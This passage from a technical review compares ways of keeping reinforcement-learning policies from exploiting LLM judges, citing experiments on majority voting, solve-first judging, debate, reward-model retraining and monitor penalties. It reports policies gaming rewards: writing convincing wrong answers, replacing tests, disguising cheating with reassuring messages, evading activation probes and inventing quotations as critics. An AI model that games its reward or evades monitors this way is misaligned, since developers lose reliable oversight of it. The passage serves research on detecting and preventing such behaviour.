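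Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, compared this reward with training on true answers. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model already specialised in mathematics, improved in both mathematics and science under majority voting. Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose model, improved on science questions at first, but its performance collapsed after 500 steps. By then, the model was converging towards a single output, which maximises agreement.

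Suppose nine of 16 answers to a question are 12 and seven are 15. The nine earn a reward and become more likely, whether or not 12 is correct. The reward reaches its maximum once all 16 agree, and a policy can get there without using any information from the question. The voters also change with every update, so there is no fixed standard to constrain the policy. Judges with frozen weights avoid this feedback, although one of the four evaluators in Rentschler and Roberts's panel was the policy itself.

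Training before reinforcement learning made a large difference. After Rahman and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on solutions with the reasoning written out, it could improve under majority voting. Training it on the same problems with only the final solutions was not enough. The model did best when they trained it on a large amount of mathematical text before the solutions with reasoning.

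In another experiment, Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the true answers with the policy's own most common wrong answer to the same problem. With 30 per cent of the answers wrong, most models learned nearly as well as with none wrong, and the Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70 per cent wrong. A judge can be far more accurate than this and still ruin a training run. This is probably because the wrong answers differ from problem to problem, so the policy cannot earn undeserved rewards by repeating one habit, whereas an empty template that a judge wrongly accepts can work on almost every problem.

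## What helps when every judge makes the same mistake?

A panel gives little protection against a wrong answer that looks right to all its members. Zhou (2026) found in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that a language model can learn to write such answers by training on its own verdicts. The same model rejected nearly all of them when it had to solve the problem before judging.

The policy, Qwen3-4B, answered GSM8K problems in a short fixed format with its reasoning mode off, which kept its accuracy low. It then judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and DPO trained it to prefer answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. After training, the judge passed 94 per cent of the answers to 1,319 test problems, up from 72 per cent, while accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent. The wrong answers had become more convincing, and were typically short and neatly laid out, with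 an arithmetic error. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the gap between pass rate and accuracy did not grow.

Zhou then showed the answers to other judges. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers that each judge accepted in one of the three runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65 | 91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 | 57 |
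| Gemma-3-12B | 76 | 92 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57 | 77 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, unanimous | 44 | 55 |

The unanimous panel was hardly stricter than Llama alone. (Averaged over the three runs, its figure after training was 65 per cent.)

Another experiment used the unanimous panel to supply the reward, making it the most direct test described here of training against a strict panel. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41 to 73 per cent, and accuracy did not change. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, also rose, from 56 to 85 per cent.

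### Solving the problem before judging

Telling the judge, Qwen3-4B, to recompute the answer and reject the policy's if uncertain did not help much, as it still accepted 71.9 per cent of the wrong answers. Zhou then required it to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and counted the policy's answer as accepted only if they matched. With this change, the judge accepted 1.2 per cent of wrong answers, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout. That test covered only 128 problems. On the full test set, with the policy's answer hidden until the judge had finished, it accepted about 1 per cent of wrong answers and 97 per cent of correct ones.

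Zhou's explanation is that a visible answer anchors the judge. A judge that reads a fluent derivation ending in 42 tends to go along with it. If the judge has already written 36, the answers differ and the policy gets no reward, however good the derivation looks. A wrong answer can pass only if the judge independently makes the same mistake, so the share of wrong answers it accepts is at most

1 − (the judge's accuracy on the problems that the policy gets wrong)

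Qwen3-4B solves about 93 per cent of the problems when it can reason, so the limit is 7 per cent. The result was even lower because two wrong answers rarely match. The recomputing judge exceeded the limit tenfold, so it cannot have worked independently of the answer it was judging.

A second limit applies to judges that do not solve the problem first. The pass rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the gap between pass rate and accuracy is at most 1 minus the policy's accuracy. This is almost true by definition, but it shows that the gap can be large only when the policy is often wrong. With 20.9 per cent accuracy before training, the gap could reach 79.1 points, and the actual gap reached 73.5. When the policy was allowed to reason, it started at 83.6 per cent accuracy and the gap was only 8.6 points. Lyu and colleagues likewise saw policies exploit judges only on hard problems.

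Solving first also worked as a training reward. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers. The method prevented reward hacking in these short runs, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed flat.

These results come from favourable conditions, because the judge could reason and the policy could not. The judge was therefore in effect writing a nearly complete answer key. In a repeat with a Gemma policy, the solving judge could write up to 2,048 tokens and the ordinary judge only 256, so extra reasoning may explain part of the difference there.

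Making a judge commit to its own solution first can backfire when the judge cannot solve the task. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, let a judge pick one program per problem, and ran hidden tests on the chosen programs. When the same 1.7-billion-parameter model was the judge, its pass rate exceeded the success rate on the hidden tests by 59 percentage points. Committing to a solution first widened the gap to 64 points, since most of the judge's solutions were wrong. The same step narrowed the gap from 38 points to 23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, and a 14-billion-parameter judge did no better.

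The judge also accepts wrong answers when it makes the same mistake as the policy. Suppose the judge fails on 30 per cent of the problems that the policy gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the policy on 60 per cent of those. Kim and colleagues found that models agreed on wrong options about that often in one multiple-choice set. The judge would then accept 18 per cent of the policy's wrong answers. Training could raise this share towards 30 per cent by favouring mistakes that the judge also makes. The method also requires answers that a script can compare, which rules out essays and most advice.

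### Giving the judge a critic

In a *debate*, a second model reads the answer and argues against it before the judge decides. Judges that would all miss an error may detect it once the second model points to the line where it occurs.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition mathematics, with rewards from a weaker, frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge can solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that and soon passed it.

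In the baseline, the judge saw only the problem and the solver's solution, while in the debate it also saw a critique. The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. The critic got the rest, so if six votes favoured the solution, the solver got 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One model learned both roles, but the critic is needed only in training.

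Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct answers that it rejects. In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, 70 are correct. A judge that accepts 63 correct and 9 wrong answers has an MCC of 0.61. If the policy learns to get 21 wrong answers accepted instead of 9, the MCC drops to 0.25, even though the judge still accepts 63 correct answers.

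Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the MCC and the policy's accuracy fell. By 30 per cent of the way through training, the policy was adding text written as if by the judge or a critic to about 90 per cent of its solutions. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the MCC held steady for much longer, and the policy's accuracy levelled off near its peak.

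| Training | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45 per cent of the gap between the judge alone and true answers. The gain in peak accuracy is small, and it rests on three baseline runs, four debate runs with different settings and one run with true answers. The statistical analysis also treats several answers to the same question as independent, which overstates the certainty of the results. For a developer who has no true answers and cannot tell when to stop training, the fact that accuracy did not decline later probably matters more than the higher peak.

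Further experiments used a weakened judge that could not reason and had to reply in fewer than 50 words. One critique helped this judge, and letting the solver reply to the critique helped it more. With both the critique and the reply, the policy came close to the accuracy it reached under the normal judge with one critique.

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a length limit, critiques grew longer and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the policy's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words fixed this but may also have cut off useful explanations. Even with limits, critics used capital letters and called minor points catastrophic, and under the handicapped judge they invented quotations.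 Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will exploit the judge unless something restrains it. They also cite a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debate raised accuracy but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

A critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compared judging with and without an independent critic on code and logic problems. Adding the critic improved the verdicts for three of five pairings of models and had no effect on the other two. It helped when the critic had this advantage over the judge, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

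Debate can expose a skipped step or a faulty calculation that every judge would have let through. It is much less likely to expose a false belief that the critic shares, and in the DeepMind experiments the critic had the same weights as the solver. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also warn that debate works only if both sides try to win. Two models that were already misaligned could cooperate to deceive the judge.

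### Retraining the judges on the policy's new answers

After a training run, developers can collect preferences on the policy's new answers, retrain the reward model on those preferences and train the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. A 7-billion-parameter gold judge labelled answers to 1,000 instructions in each round.

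In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at large divergences. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the last round.

The best version trained each new reward model on the data from all rounds and restarted the policy from its original weights. Part of its advantage may come from having four times as much data. But a reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also did far better than the first one, so fresh answers helped even without more data. Taking the mean or minimum over the reward models from different rounds worked less well than pooling the data when those models had 70 million parameters, but came close at 160 million.

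Restarting the policy mattered because over-optimised policies were hard to correct. When Wolf and colleagues instead kept training the previous round's policy, it over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered. Fixing a judge late in a run may therefore not fix a policy that has already exploited it.

Fresh labels can correct an error that every reward model shares, as long as the labellers do not share it. For example, if all the reward models overrate lists, people can compare the new list-filled answers with plain ones and show that lists are no better. But if the labellers themselves favour long answers, more labels from them will confirm that bias. An experiment with a gold judge cannot reveal this bias.

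When each judge checks a different requirement, a developer also has to work out which one needs retraining. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, show that an obvious way of doing this goes wrong as the policy improves. Suppose a mathematics answer succeeds only if it is correct and in the required format, and a developer tests the format checker by how well its scores separate successes from failures among the policy's latest answers. Write q for the share of failures that are in the right format. A perfect format checker always ranks a success above a badly formatted answer, but it can only tie on the rest, and a tie counts as half. Its AUC, the chance of ranking a random success above a random failure, is therefore

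(1 − q) × 1 + q × ½ = 1 − q/2

In the GSM8K experiment, training raised q from 0.16 to 0.96 because the policy learned the format faster than the mathematics. The AUC of a perfect format checker then falls from 0.92 to 0.52, barely better than chance, even though it still checks the format without error.

Acting on that figure can make a checker worse. In a separate test, the checker had to decide whether a program for analysing heart signals met fixed limits on time and memory. It was retrained on the policy's latest answers, labelled by overall success rather than by whether they met the limits. Its AUC on earlier answers fell from 1.00 to about 0.9 for a neural network, and to between 0.5 and 0.6 for decision trees, and it let through more programs that broke the limits. Labelling the answers by whether they met the limits did not always prevent this, because the latest answers contained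 so few violations to learn from. Adding older answers back into the training data kept the AUC at 1.00.

Cieślak and Łubiński used small checkers and did not retrain a language-model judge. Still, their result, like Wolf and colleagues', supports keeping the old data. Once a policy stops making a mistake, its new answers contain no examples from which a judge could learn to recognise it.

### Searching for errors with a second reward model

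Instead of waiting for the policy to find a judge's errors, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a separate policy to look for them. It tries to write answers that the target reward model likes and a second reward model dislikes. If the target scores an answer above the average for ordinary answers to that prompt, the searching policy earns

target's score − λ × second model's score

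where λ is usually greater than 1. The method then adds about 1,000 of the answers it finds to the preference data, each as the rejected half of a pair with an ordinary good answer, and trains the reward model again from scratch. After two rounds the search no longer succeeded.

The search misled three leading reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters, more than 80 per cent of the time. The models gave high scores to answers without punctuation and to answers with random text in the middle. Policies could train against the repaired reward models for about three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared.

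Bukharin and colleagues also measured how disagreement between two reward models correlates with a gold score. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary answers, so disagreement barely predicted quality there. It was −0.70 on the answers that the search found, where disagreement was much larger. A penalty for disagreement may therefore add mostly noise in normal training, but large disagreements are a good way to find examples for retraining.

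The formula steers the search away from errors that both models make. With λ at 2, an answer that scores +2 from the target and −1 from the second model gets a total of 4, while one that scores +2 from both gets −2. The method can remove an error that a whole panel shares if the developer finds a second model that does not share it. It also treats the second model as right whenever the two disagree strongly, so it could add a good but unusual answer to the data as a bad example if the second model underrates it.

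### Checks that stay outside the reward

Without changing the judges, a developer can watch for the point where the policy stops improving, but cannot detect it from the judges' own scores, even on problems the policy has never trained on. In the DeepMind baseline, the reward on unseen problems rose while accuracy fell. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a trick for misleading a judge works on nearly any question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the problem.

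A held-out judge revealed the decline in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiments. In Zhou's experiment, one would have given false reassurance, because the held-out model, Qwen3-14B, accepted more and more wrong answers, just like the training judge. Qwen3-14B would probably have caught most of them if it had solved the problems before judging the answers. A held-out check should therefore use a different method from the training judges, as well as a different model.

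Verified answers do not have this weakness, and a small set can reveal a large failure. In a sample of 50 answers from Zhou's trained policy, about 10 would be correct, although the judge would have accepted 47. Detecting smaller changes requires far more answers. At 75 per cent accuracy, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 6 points for a sample of 200 and about 2 points for a sample of 2,000. The gain from debate is also roughly 2 points.

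Verified answers can also improve the reward itself, as in Rentschler and Roberts's runs with true answers to 1 per cent of the problems.

Early stopping uses a check to choose a version of the policy, which is itself a mild form of optimisation. Suppose 20 saved versions are all 75 per cent accurate, and the developer tests each on a separate sample of 200 answers. The best score will be about 5.7 points too high on average. Testing the chosen version again on new prompts gives an unbiased estimate. Stopping early also gives up whatever the policy could still have learned from a better reward.

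### When the check joins the reward

A check that detects reward hacking can also be used as a penalty in training. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, did this with Qwen3-4B on programming problems where the policy could earn the reward by replacing the tests. Their two monitors were a language-model judge (Qwen3 235B) and a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations.

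Most runs still ended in reward hacking with either monitor as a penalty. The policy learned to surround its code with explanations and reassuring printed messages that made the cheating look harmless. With probes, the policy first exploited the probe's existing errors, and later its activations shifted so that the probe missed more of the cheating.

Accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well a monitor would work. Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors that gave the correct verdict except on a random 10 or 30 per cent of answers. These worked at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because random errors leave no pattern to learn. With the 90 per cent accurate monitor, cheating earned less than a genuine attempt, averaging 0.8 points compared with about 1.25.

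Holding some judges out of training gave only partial protection. In the runs examined, the training monitor's accuracy fell by 43 per cent, and the accuracy of three held-out judges fell by 30 to 34 per cent on the same answers. Judges that the policy never trained against can therefore still share the monitor's errors.

Weak or infrequent penalties for flagged answers did not stop the cheating. Strong penalties suppressed it but encouraged evasion, and with the heaviest graduated penalty, 40 per cent of the runs collapsed into giving almost only wrong answers. Dropping flagged answers from the training data instead of penalising them stopped the shift in activations that defeated the probes, but gave no benefit with language-model judges.

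More capable judges worked better, as did monitors set to flag more answers, though these also raised more false alarms. Easier problems helped too. Without a monitor, every run on the hard problems ended in reward hacking, compared with 60 per cent of runs on the easiest set. Combining these changes helped in a task where the policy wrote short biographies and could gain reward by inventing facts. A judge used as a simple penalty had no effect in that task, but an improved version cut the rate of reward hacking by 86 percentage points, compared with only 9 for an improved probe.

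### Choosing between the measures

| Measure | What it adds | Main cost | Where a developer can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving first | The judge's own answer | A full solution to each problem | Tasks with short answers that the judge can usually find |
| Debate | An argument against the answer | A critique for each answer and a longer training run | Tasks where a critic can point to a flaw; the training evidence is from mathematics |
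| Retraining on new answers | Fresh labels | Labelling and another training run in each round | Tasks that people can judge reliably |
| Adversarial retraining | A second reward model's opinion | A training run to find errors, then a new reward model | Tasks with two reward models that err differently |
| Held-out judge | Another model's opinion | Scoring a sample of answers | Almost any task |
| Verified answers | The truth for some prompts | Expert time, unless answers already exist | Tasks with answers that someone can confirm |

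Afrin and Shihab's proof implies that every measure must add new information or an assumption. Fresh human labels and verified answers add information from outside the models. The other measures rely mainly on more computation and on assumptions about the models' errors. Having the judge solve the problem first assumes that the judge and the policy rarely make the same mistake, and debate assumes that real flaws are easier to argue for than invented ones.

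For math problems the judge can solve, the natural choice is to have it solve them before grading. This may take little compute, since the judge can solve each problem once and use the result for all 16 answers in a group. On harder problems with checkable steps, a critic is more useful, especially if it is stronger than the judge. Verified answers for a few hundred prompts are worth having in both cases, because they test the assumption the method depends on.

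There are fewer options for open-ended writing, because no script can check whether two essays match and nobody has yet shown that debate training works on such tasks. Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose testing debate training on these tasks with a stronger held-out judge in place of ground truth, but this test would miss any error that the held-out judge also makes. Human judgements of the policy's latest answers are then the main source of outside information, but they are expensive to collect.

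If the shared error comes from the rubric, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, a critic or held-out judge that follows the same rubric will repeat it. A comparison without the rubric exposed the problem in those experiments. Running one occasionally takes very little effort and needs no new model.
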